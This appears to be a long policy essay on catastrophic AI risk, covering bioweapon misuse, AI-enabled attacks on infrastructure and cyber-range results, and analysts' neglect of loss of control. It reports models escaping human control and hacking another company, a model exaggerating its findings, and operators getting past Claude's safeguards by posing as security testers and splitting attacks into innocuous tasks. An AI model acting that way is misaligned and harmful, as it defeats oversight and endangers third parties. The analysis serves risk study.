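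The last two cases involved toxins, and the filters hardly interfered with them. Anthropic had designed the filters to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, not to stop experts from studying new compounds that might become medicines or poisons. The company also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversary states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

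The cases are fairly good evidence that state-linked scientists want these models enough to evade the controls on them, but Anthropic does not take the cases as evidence that an attack with Claude's help is imminent. The cases are much weaker evidence about amateurs, because a terrorist might use a downloaded model that no company can monitor, and because Anthropic chose these cases for being notable. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's account without the details it withheld.

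Anthropic concluded that filters alone can't separate good uses of advanced biology from bad ones, and that it should offer its strongest biological capabilities only to users it has vetted. Its newest models follow that plan. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research must apply to use Mythos, which has the same underlying model. Vetting should exclude most amateurs, but it will be harder to apply to people like the bird flu researcher, who worked in what Anthropic called a credible institutional context.

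## Why do some weapons specialists object to the AI bioterrorism scenario?

Some people with long experience of chemical and biological weapons think the AI scenario has come to dominate their field. April Arnold has spent 15 years helping the United States carry out arms-control agreements, including more than ten on the programme that destroyed its chemical weapons. Al Mauroni, who found in 2014 that the attack forecast by the WMD Commission had not happened, has worked on military defence against these weapons for 40 years. In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, Arnold and Mauroni (2026) describe current conversations about unconventional weapons as "so fantastical as to be unserious".

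Arnold and Mauroni concede that worries about chatbots and engineered diseases may be valid. But they complain that hypothetical attacks get the headlines while Russia is using chloropicrin, a choking agent that dates from the First World War, against Ukrainian forces, and the Chinese military is rethinking biological warfare. They want existing weapons to remain the priority until someone produces a threat assessment that does more than show an AI-enabled attack is possible.

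### Lost expertise

Arnold and Mauroni describe this as an old problem. By their account, technical advisers with experience of the weapons guided Cold War debates, but after September 2001 people from other fields took over and relied on untested scenarios. American leaders then had to improvise when Syria used chemical weapons.

Meanwhile, the government was losing its specialists. Congress ended an annual report on counterproliferation programmes in 2013, and the Pentagon closed an advisory committee on threat reduction in 2019. A conference series that brought together policy officials and technical staff lapsed after 2023. The second Trump administration then moved to shrink or close several more bodies, including the FBI's directorate for weapons of mass destruction and the equivalent office at the Department of Homeland Security.

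Several of these cuts came before ChatGPT, so excitement about AI can't have caused them. The complaint is more that officials now have fewer specialists to tell them when a scenario is far-fetched. Arnold and Mauroni also fear that the government will spread the same money over a longer list of imagined weapons. They report that the Pentagon's budget for chemical and biological defence has been roughly flat for 20 years, but don't identify any AI project that has taken money from it.

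There is also some evidence that the military still takes the threat of state biological weapons seriously. Tucker (2026), in *AI-powered biowarfare is coming; the Army lays plans to ‘fight through’ it*, reports on a new US Army strategy for winning in a "bio-contested environment" by 2035. The headline is about AI, so in this case concern about AI may have drawn attention to the threat from states.

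Arnold and Mauroni's conclusion that unconventional weapons have not become "more complex and dangerous" is weaker, because they do not discuss the uplift trials, which give some reason to think that AI already helps trained biologists plan. Their point about states is better supported. A month after their article, Anthropic disclosed biological cases, most of which involved scientists with state links and none of which was a terrorist plot.

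### The lone attacker with a virus

Hersman and Nelson accept that AI has made it easier to engineer a pandemic, but they object that companies and their advisers concentrate on a single "lone wolf virus terrorist" and give much less attention to chemical weapons, improvised explosives, diseases that don't spread between people, organised groups and states.

Making sarin involves entirely different technical steps from making a virus, so a model's score on a virology test is little evidence of how much it could help with sarin. Hersman and Nelson therefore want separate tests for each kind of weapon. They note that some companies publish results on pandemics without any detail on chemical or explosive attacks. They also suspect that companies have retreated from some safety commitments partly because they lack the classified information needed to meet them. Governments have that information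 but don't have the companies' records of suspicious users, so Hersman and Nelson propose joint teams cleared to see both.

There is a reasonable case for concentrating on pandemics. If a chemical attack would kill 1,000 people and a pandemic ten million, the chemical attack would have to be 10,000 times as likely for the expected deaths to be equal. Hersman and Nelson reply that smaller attacks are more probable and can still devastate communities. They also think someone who explores a chemical attack today may be rehearsing for a biological one. Aum Shinrikyo moved in the opposite direction, from biological weapons to sarin, but in either order, an investigator who notices the first effort has a chance to stop the second.

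Organised groups have also been experimenting with AI. In CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, the terrorism analyst Peter Bergen describes the Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich's interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian militant group. They had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, and members of Islamic State had trained them in person. None of this involved weapons of mass destruction, but it suggests that a safety test confined to viruses would miss what some terrorists are already doing.

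The evidence on al-Qaeda is more about intent. *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* (Harmouch, 2025) cites recent publications in which the group reaffirms its interest in such weapons. In June 2025 a senior figure in its Arabian branch repeated a promise of attacks larger than those of 2001. This promise doesn't show that al-Qaeda has a weapons programme, but Harmouch argues that new safe havens, weaker American intelligence coverage and the spread of dual-use technology make the old ambition more practical.

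### What counts as a weapon of mass destruction?

Many specialists also dislike the term "weapon of mass destruction" (WMD) because it groups weapons whose effects differ enormously. A United Nations commission defined it in 1948 to cover atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, along with any future weapon of comparable destructive effect. According to Enemark (2011), in *Farewell to WMD*, people nearly always used the term to mean nuclear weapons until about 1991. It then became a common political label, and prosecutors applied it to pipe bombs and to the shoe bomb that Richard Reid tried to set off on an airliner. Carus (2012), in *Defining "Weapons of Mass Destruction" (Revised)*, identified more than 40 definitions with some official standing.

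Mauroni was unhappy with the term "weapons of mass destruction" well before chatbots. The Heritage Foundation's *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2017), a notice for a talk on his book, says people apply the term to everything from grams of ricin to megaton nuclear weapons.

President Trump stretched the term further in December 2025, when he declared illicit fentanyl a weapon of mass destruction because two milligrams can kill. The White House's *Designating Fentanyl as a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (2025) also told officials to use intelligence on weapons proliferation to find smugglers. Arnold and Mauroni believe the only purpose was to justify controversial military operations. They add that governments can't redefine the term freely because treaties use it. Brookings' *Will designating fentanyl as a WMD misfire?* warns that controls on actual nuclear, chemical and biological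 weapons could weaken if governments began labelling other strong drugs the same way.

Enemark would drop the term "weapons of mass destruction" altogether. Nuclear weapons reliably destroy cities, but only 2 or 3 per cent of the soldiers gassed on the Western Front died. Biological weapons might kill very few people or a great many, and the term draws attention to the worst case, which Enemark considers the least likely.

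He traces some of the alarm about them to a 1993 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. The office estimated that a missile carrying 30 kilograms of anthrax spores could kill 30,000 to 100,000 people in a city like Washington, slightly more than its estimate for an atomic bomb. It admitted that its figures rested on "somewhat arbitrary assumptions", but officials and academics usually left this out when they cited them. In 1997 the defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half the population of Washington. Casagrande used his box of test tubes to make his point in much the same way.

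Kallenborn (2020), in *In Defense of 'WMD'*, thinks the term is still useful. "CBRN" is more precise, but it also groups an acid attack with a nuclear bomb, and it has no rule for deciding whether a new weapon belongs on the list. The UN definition of WMD has one, since it includes any new weapon whose effect is comparable to that of the weapons already listed. Kallenborn argues that a large swarm of armed autonomous drones could qualify, and that treaties banning weapons of mass destruction from the seabed and outer space would then cover it.

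A virus designed with AI is still a biological weapon, and existing law already covers it. Broad comparisons cause the confusion, such as Gladstone's claim that AI creates risks comparable to weapons of mass destruction. That term can mean either a shoe bomb or a hydrogen bomb, so an official can learn very little from the claim about how many people might die.

### What the past record can show

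The history of terrorism gives the sceptics a good deal of support. Bergen recounts in CTC Sentinel that al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch set off chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007, but that the deaths came from the explosions rather than the chlorine. Islamic State at one point ruled and taxed more people than live in New York City, yet it produced only weak mustard gas. The gunman who attacked the Pulse nightclub in Orlando in 2016 killed 49 people, about ten times as many as the anthrax letters, without training from any terrorist group. Terrorists have mostly preferred guns and vehicles because they are easy to get and effective.

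Bergen nevertheless thinks AI and synthetic biology may change this. He quotes the strategist Thomas Schelling's warning, from a 1962 book on Pearl Harbor, about the tendency "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". Past groups failed with the tools and advice available to them, so their failures are weaker evidence about a group with much better advice. Bergen also cites a test by the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, in which 15 of 27 AI models gave information about these weapons that went beyond what was publicly available.

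His other reason is less persuasive. He trusts the present warnings more than those before the Iraq war because they come from AI executives rather than politicians. Executives know their products, but they also have commercial interests, and few have worked on weapons. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expects AI's main effects to be less dramatic, making propaganda, recruitment and planning easier.

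### How many expected deaths?

Those who worry about rare attacks also argue that the consequences would be extreme. An invented example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that somewhere in the world a group makes one serious attempt to start a pandemic every five years, or 0.2 attempts a year. Each attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, and a success kills ten million people. Multiplying these three numbers gives the expected deaths per year:

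0.2 × 0.001 × 10,000,000 = 2,000

If AI raises an attempt's chance of success to 1 per cent, the result is an average of 20,000 deaths a year, even though 99 in 100 attempts would still fail. That average describes actual years poorly, since nobody dies in nearly all of them and ten million people die in a very few.

Past experience can hardly show whether each attempt to cause a pandemic has a 0.1 per cent or a 1 per cent chance of success. There would be about six attempts in thirty years. The chance that all six fail is 99.4 per cent in the first case and 94 per cent in the second, so thirty years without a man-made pandemic are almost as likely at the higher risk as at the lower.

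However, the same calculation supports the sceptics if they choose different numbers:

| Serious attempts | Chance of success | Deaths if one succeeds | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every 5 years | 0.1% | 10 million | 2,000 |
| One every 5 years | 1% | 10 million | 20,000 |
| One every 50 years | 1% | 10 million | 2,000 |
| One every 50 years | 0.1% | 100,000 | 2 |

Someone who accepts that AI makes success ten times as likely, but thinks serious attempts are ten times rarer, would again estimate 2,000. Nobody can show that any of the four figures in the table is wrong, even though the highest is 10,000 times the lowest.

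The number of attempts is uncertain because few cases are public and it is hard to tell which were serious. The University of Maryland keeps a database of non-state actors' involvement with these weapons, but the US government stopped funding it in 2024. Arnold and Mauroni suggest that AI companies pay for it, which would be a cheap way to improve estimates of the number of attempts. The number of deaths depends on the disease, on how quickly health officials respond, and on whether the pathogen behaves as its maker intended.

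Uplift trials measure only part of an attacker's chance of success. The main laboratory trial found a 1.4-fold improvement, though this estimate is very uncertain. If the same improvement applied to the whole attack, expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 2,800 a year. If an attacker had to complete five such tasks in a row and got the same help with each, the chance of success would rise more than fivefold, and expected deaths would rise to about 10,800 a year. The trial's volunteers showed no such compounding when they had to complete several tasks, but they were using models from mid-2025.

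Arnold and Mauroni's distinction between the possible and the plausible matters because planners who take seriously any attack that nobody can rule out will always put a frightening enough scenario first, however little evidence supports it. But if they wait for an actual attack as evidence, that attack may cause a pandemic.

### Warning signs agreed in advance

In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Raj Panjabi (2026) proposes that governments decide now what evidence would make them act. He describes an alert in 2023, when H5N1 bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. Panjabi told him to wait, because officials had already agreed that the trigger would be sustained spread between people. Data from nearby emergency rooms showed no unusual rise in cases.

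For AI, he is watching for three developments and pairs each with a measure:

- Someone without advanced training uses AI to solve laboratory problems that used to require an expert's judgement. This calls for independent evaluators to test models before release.
- Someone orders a dangerous AI-generated sequence from a DNA supplier or runs it through an automated laboratory. This calls for tools that can mark and trace the output of biological design systems.
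- Evidence appears that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work. This calls for wider screening by DNA suppliers, by laboratories that run experiments for remote customers, and of machines that make DNA on a laboratory bench.

Panjabi looks for signs that people can turn a chatbot's answers to dangerous questions into physical work. The answers alone would not count as a trigger. Arnold and Mauroni also want better evidence about whether people can do that work. Agreed triggers would give both sides something to check and leave officials less room to panic or explain a warning away.

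The proposal needs more detail before it could work like the bird flu trigger. "Substantially" could mean a 20 per cent improvement or a tenfold one, so someone would have to choose the figure and the experiment that measures it. Several of the measures would also have to be in place already. Without a way to trace AI-generated sequences, for example, a supplier might fill an order for a dangerous sequence without knowing that AI had designed it, and nobody would see the second warning sign.

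## How did attacks on critical infrastructure become a catastrophic AI scenario?

AI clearly helps people break into computers, though researchers still disagree about how much it helps them in a laboratory. During 2026 the best models went from sometimes taking over a small, poorly defended test network to taking over a hardened one in every completed run. Security officials had feared for decades that hackers would cut off power, water or banking, and these results made the fear more urgent. Whether such an attack would kill many people is less certain, because past attacks on infrastructure have mostly cost money.

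### Ukraine's power cuts, NotPetya and Volt Typhoon

In 2012 the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that might derail trains, contaminate water supplies or shut down the power grid. Nothing on that scale has happened. The best-known attack on a grid came in December 2015, when Russian hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers. The hackers had spent months inside the companies' networks. Engineers drove to the substations and restored power by hand within about six hours. A year later, malware built to operate grid equipment cut power to about a fifth of Kyiv for roughly an hour.

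NotPetya, malware that copied itself from computer to computer, did far more damage. In June 2017 Russian military intelligence hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. The malware made files permanently unreadable and reached companies around the world within hours. The White House put the cost at about $10 billion, more than the estimate for the anthrax letters, but there are no confirmed deaths. The shipping line Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days.

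In February 2024, American agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, had entered the networks of energy, water, transport and communications companies and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. Volt Typhoon was hard to notice because it used stolen passwords and the networks' own administrative tools. The targets made little sense for spying, so the agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt services in a crisis or war. As far as the public knows, it has not sabotaged anything.

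Criminals have also disrupted essential services, usually for money. In 2021 a gang locked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, and the company shut its pipeline for several days, causing fuel shortages in the south-eastern United States. A similar attack in 2024 delayed blood tests in London, and a hospital trust later concluded that the delay contributed to one patient's death. In 2016 North Korean hackers tried to steal almost $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank and got away with $81 million.

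States that could cause a long blackout would risk retaliation, and criminals generally want their victims to stay in business and pay. AI is a worry partly because it could give the same skills to someone without these reasons for restraint.

### An AI-run spying campaign

An operation like the one in Ukraine used to require a skilled team. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described how a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins and estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work.

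The operators chose the targets and told Claude that they worked for a security firm testing its clients' defences. Their software split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. In one example, Claude spent two to six hours copying a database, sorting its contents by intelligence value and creating a hidden account for later use. A person spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results. People also decided when to move from scouting to attacking, and whether to use stolen passwords.

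If people do only 10 to 20 per cent of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude often exaggerated its findings or reported passwords that didn't work, and the operators had to check its claims.

Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, reported that some respected experts treated the campaign as a reason to invest in defence at once, while others had questions about Anthropic's account. The company named no victims and published no technical traces, such as server addresses, that other security teams could look for on their own networks. Even by Anthropic's account, the campaign was espionage by a well-resourced group using mostly standard tools. That makes it weak evidence that an amateur could black out a city with AI's help, though it is decent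 evidence that AI saves such a group labour.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Five months later, Anthropic decided not to release a new model to the public because it was too good at hacking. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another flaw was in a line of code in video software that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching it.

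Project Glasswing gave about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, early access to the model so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join. By October the company was offering three levels of access to its strongest models to security professionals who passed its checks.

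### Britain's test networks

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model attacks on its own. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small company with weak defences, and a full takeover requires 32 steps. AISI has published two estimates of how long a human expert would need, 14 hours and 20 hours. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8 on the same budget. Giving a model ten times as much text to work with improved results by up to 59 per cent and required money but no skill from the person running it.

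AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish one of the two cyber ranges. It initially failed the other, Cooling Tower, which is built around industrial controls, because it got stuck in the ordinary office computers that came first. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had solved both.

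| Test network | Model | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

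AISI also estimates the length of the tasks that models can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Over a year, the faster rate means almost a sixfold increase rather than a threefold one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. Mythos Preview completed all of the longest tasks, so these tests can no longer measure the best models well.

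AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this network had stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, unlike it, no deliberately planted way in. Zero Energy was supposed to last longer as a test, but the two Astra models, both from OpenAI, solved it the first time AISI used it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had achieved the best result on The Last Ones, never solved Zero Energy.

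The attacks were also cheap. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve runs don't prove that the model always succeeds, since a model with a 78 per cent success rate would do the same about one time in 20. But an attacker could tolerate some failures, because another attempt would cost only about $168.

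The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the network had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders, and that a setup mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though it didn't give them any passwords. The results therefore can't show whether a model could avoid detection, or how well it would break in from outside. AISI still calls the results a floor on the models' ability, because passing a test doesn't show the most a model can do.

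OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for hacking, its highest level. Under OpenAI's criteria, a model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. AISI's result supports the rating on the second criterion. The security company Irregular tested the earlier model on real software and hardware, which is closer to the first. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the hardest category, "Elite".

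OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and vets people who want fuller access, but open-weight models are catching up. AISI found that they were six to ten months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks in 2025. The Decoder reports that by 2026 the gap had narrowed to four or five months on short tasks, though it was wider on simulated networks. If a five-month lag applied to Zero Energy, anyone could download a model of this kind by about April 2027. But AISI warns that the earlier gap doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the jumps of 2026.

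### From a break-in to mass harm

Taking over a company's office network doesn't turn off anyone's water. An attacker who wanted to cause mass harm would usually have to:

1. get into the organisation's office network
2. move through it and collect passwords
3. cross into the separate network that controls the machinery
4. learn how that particular plant works and damage it despite its safety devices
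5. do this at many sites at once and keep staff from restoring the service

AI models have carried out the first two steps in real attacks as well as simulations. In July 2026, OpenAI said that models it was testing had escaped human control and hacked another company (ABC News, *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*, 2026). A runaway AI would need the same hacking skill. In most of the break-ins during tests that summer, the models used basic methods such as reusing exposed passwords.

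There is less evidence about what AI can do once an attacker reaches the machinery. Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on industrial controls, and a model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts with no defenders present. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how researchers at an American national laboratory used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant, much faster than they could have without it. Both tests were simulations, whereas real plants differ from one another and have safety devices that can defeat even skilled attackers. In 2017, hackers who tampered with the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant triggered a shutdown, which exposed them.

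There is no public evidence that AI can carry out the last step, which is where a serious disruption would become a catastrophe. Much depends on whether the sites share a weakness. Suppose an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of shutting down each of 50 utilities. If the utilities are independent, about five will fail, and the chance that half or more fail together is about one in a trillion. If all 50 depend on the same flawed program, there may be a 10 per cent chance that they all fail. The average is five in both cases, but only the second carries a real risk of a national emergency. NotPetya spread so widely because of shared software, and the flaws Mythos Preview found were in operating systems that run much of the world's infrastructure.

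NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) predicts AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. The forecast is of attempts, which could cause only a few hours' disruption, as most earlier ones did.

### Do defenders gain as much?

Defenders can use the same models, with some advantages. A software company can examine its own code before release, while an outsider may have only the finished program. Defenders can also get access to models first, which was the point of Project Glasswing. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to help fix 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model. AISI used several models to test its own cloud systems for two weeks and fixed the real faults it found. Once a flaw is fixed in a widely used program, no attacker can exploit it in an up-to-date copy, so easier bug-finding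 could favour defenders in the long run.

People can now find flaws much faster than they can fix them. Anthropic's progress update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May. Anthropic had disclosed 530 such flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had fixed 75, or 14 per cent. Most had not had long to respond, since a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average and the usual deadline is 90 days. But many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

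A fix also protects only those who install it, and releasing it can put everyone else at greater risk, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what the flaw was. If an AI model does that in a day and a water company installs updates every three months, the company may be exposed for most of that time. Utilities have to test updates before installing them, because their equipment is often decades old and a faulty update could interrupt the supply. Small utilities may have no security staff. In May 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency said that more than 70 per cent of the water systems it had recently inspected were violating basic security-planning requirements, and that some still used default passwords.

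Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks AI will help attackers more than defenders for now, because defenders cannot yet use it as freely (Martin 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). A criminal can run an AI agent on a stranger's network without caring whether it breaks something, but a hospital that gave an agent the same freedom on its own network might shut down a ward.

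Events since then partly support him. In September software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, predicted an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in early November. Three weeks later the agency said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that none of the weaknesses involved were new, and that attackers were often combining existing hacking software with cheap open models.

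So the immediate danger to a small utility comes less from a model like GPT-6.2 Astra than from a much weaker one and an old password. Ordinary precautions still work against such attacks. Utilities would be safer if they changed default passwords, required two-factor authentication, kept the machinery separate from the office network, and could run the plant by hand, as the Ukrainian engineers did.

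### Cyberattacks and biological attacks compared

The infrastructure and biological scenarios involve different attackers. States and criminal gangs hack constantly, for intelligence, money or an advantage in a future war. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make them faster and more efficient but judges that it is unlikely to change their goals. The most feared biological attacker is a terrorist who wants mass death, and such people are rare. Analysts can count cyberattacks month by month to see whether AI is increasing them, but serious biological plots are so few that even a tenfold increase might go unnoticed for years.

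Researchers can also measure a model's hacking ability far more easily than its ability in biology. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November and published its results on 1 December. The main laboratory trial in biology took volunteers eight weeks, and they could work only with a harmless virus, whereas a model can carry out a complete break-in on a simulated network without hurting anyone. This helps explain why hacking is now the easiest AI danger for governments to write rules about, as President Trump did in his order of June 2026.

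Biological weapons could kill far more people than cyberattacks. A virus and a computer worm both copy themselves, as Bill Joy feared new technologies would, but Maersk could wipe its computers and start again. A cyberattack kills indirectly, by depriving people of heat, clean water or medical care, and the toll depends on how long that lasts. When a winter storm struck Texas in February 2021, more than ten million people lost power, many of them for days, and the state counted 246 deaths from the storm, mostly from cold. A blackout of the same severity that affected 93 million people would kill about 2,300 if deaths rose in proportion. A blackout that lasted for months could be far worse, because hospitals, water pumps and food deliveries would fail together, but no attack has come close to causing one.

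Whether an attack on infrastructure is "catastrophic" therefore depends on whether economic damage counts. Under CNAS's definition it does, but only if the damage is at first more than a state can manage. NotPetya did not meet that condition, because no major government lost its ability to cope. A 2015 scenario from the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge might qualify. In it, hackers damage 50 generators in the north-eastern United States and leave 93 million people without power, at a cost of between $243 billion and $1 trillion. Under Chin's stricter threshold, this scenario would count only if it severely disrupted the global order, because it would probably kill far fewer than several million people.

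Many smaller cyberattacks can also add up to catastrophic damage. Anthropic cites a rough estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, equal to the damage from 50 NotPetya attacks. If AI raised that by a fifth, the increase would equal ten more NotPetyas a year, spread over so many victims that governments might never declare an emergency.

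## Why did security analysts accept misuse before loss of control?

In May 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT, Richard Danzig warned American defence officials that they would sometimes lose control of the technologies they were creating. Danzig, a co-author of the study of Aum Shinrikyo, argued in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* that complex new systems would produce accidents, sabotage and unplanned effects. He thought that keeping "humans in the loop" would help little, and less over time. His idea of losing control was broader than AI systems acting against the people responsible for them, and his examples included accidental releases of pathogens and computer viruses. Still, his readers had met the idea that people could lose control of a technology without an enemy causing it.

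So security analysts already knew the phrase "loss of control" when they set that danger aside and took up misuse. They may have preferred misuse because it has a human enemy, because agencies already dealt with the weapons involved, or because researchers could test it. It may also have suited the rivalry with China, had better-funded promoters, or sounded more respectable. Any explanation has to fit an awkward sequence in which most of the prominent official documents of 2023 and 2024 mentioned both dangers, most of those from 2025 onwards left out loss of control, and some think tanks took it up again in 2026.

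### Securitisation theory

In a 1998 book, the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out a theory of how an issue becomes a matter of security, a process they called securitisation. The theory leaves open whether the danger is real. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) gives the example of traffic accidents, which kill many more people each year than terrorism, though only terrorism has led governments to suspend civil rights and go to war.

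The process has three steps:

1. Someone with authority declares that a danger threatens the survival of something valuable, such as a state, an economy or a species.
2. That person calls for emergency measures that the normal rules would not allow.
3. An audience, which may be the public or other officials, accepts or rejects the claim.

A claim that something is a security threat is only a "securitising move" until its audience accepts it. Amodei's warning to senators about biological attacks in July 2023 came close to being such a move. NTI made one at a Munich Security Conference, where it put senior leaders through a fictional AI and biology crisis. Severance, who described the exercise for NTI, explains that simulated newscasts make the crisis feel real and motivate participants to prevent one.

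AI scientists and executives had made a similar move about human extinction in May 2023, in a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Unlike Amodei, they asked their audience to protect humanity. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) analysed 25 texts from American agencies, technical experts and news media. They found that the experts mostly wanted to protect humanity, while the agencies wanted to protect the United States. Drawing on Buzan and Wæver, they suggest that people rally more readily round a nation than round humanity because a nation has a clear rival.

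That could explain why an appeal on behalf of humanity did little to persuade officials who work for one country. But as Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also point out, an AI system that escaped control would endanger individual states too, so someone could have presented this as a national threat from the start.

By the theory's strict test, officials never fully accepted misuse as a security threat either, because they mostly didn't adopt emergency measures. Biden's 2023 order made companies report on their training and test results, which Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells compare to ordinary practice in the drug and aviation industries. They distinguish the language of threat, which involves a named adversary and urgent measures, from the language of risk, which involves prevention and routine management. About 20 per cent of the phrases they coded in Biden's order concerned regulation, and under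 2 per cent concerned military uses. In a report by the National Security Commission on AI, which advised Congress and the president, about 3 per cent concerned regulation and about 11 per cent concerned military uses. That report referred to China 696 times.

Officials mostly treated misuse as a risk to manage, but the export controls that the Trump administration used against two Anthropic models in June 2026 came closer to an emergency measure. The theory describes well how this happened, but it can't predict which of two warnings an audience will accept.

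### Did analysts need an enemy?

Threat analysis asks who might attack and why, but analysts also take accidents seriously, even though they have no attacker. In 1991 a software error kept a Patriot missile battery from intercepting a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003 Patriots shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) credits such incidents with prompting decades of investment in testing military systems.

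Analysts were also ready to imagine AI accidents. *Catalyzing Crisis*, CNAS's June 2024 primer, covers financial meltdowns caused by trading software and countries with AI in their command systems accidentally launching weapons at each other. *Killer Apps*, a 2019 Foreign Affairs essay, said there was "no need to fear a robot uprising" because the real threat would come from humans. But the essay was mainly about governments that might rush unsafe systems into use out of carelessness and fear of losing a race, rather than malice.

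Danzig's argument suggests a more modest version of the explanation, which is that analysts could accept that accidents were a risk and still have more to offer against enemies. Deterrence discourages people who intend harm but does nothing about accidents, and Danzig wanted the military to shift some of its effort from preparing for malevolence to preparing for inadvertent events. Police can watch terrorists and courts can jail them, but nobody had an equivalent procedure for a model that deceives its operators.

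*Off Target* makes that problem more familiar by comparing a misaligned model, one that pursues something other than its intended objective, with a model that an enemy has tampered with. The two may behave alike, and many of the same tools can detect both. The paper also compares an AI system that helps build its successors to an employee with trusted access. This is decent evidence that security analysts find loss of control easier to work with when it resembles an adversary. It doesn't explain why people who worried about missile batteries and trading software had found AI takeover so hard to believe.

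### Dangers that agencies already owned

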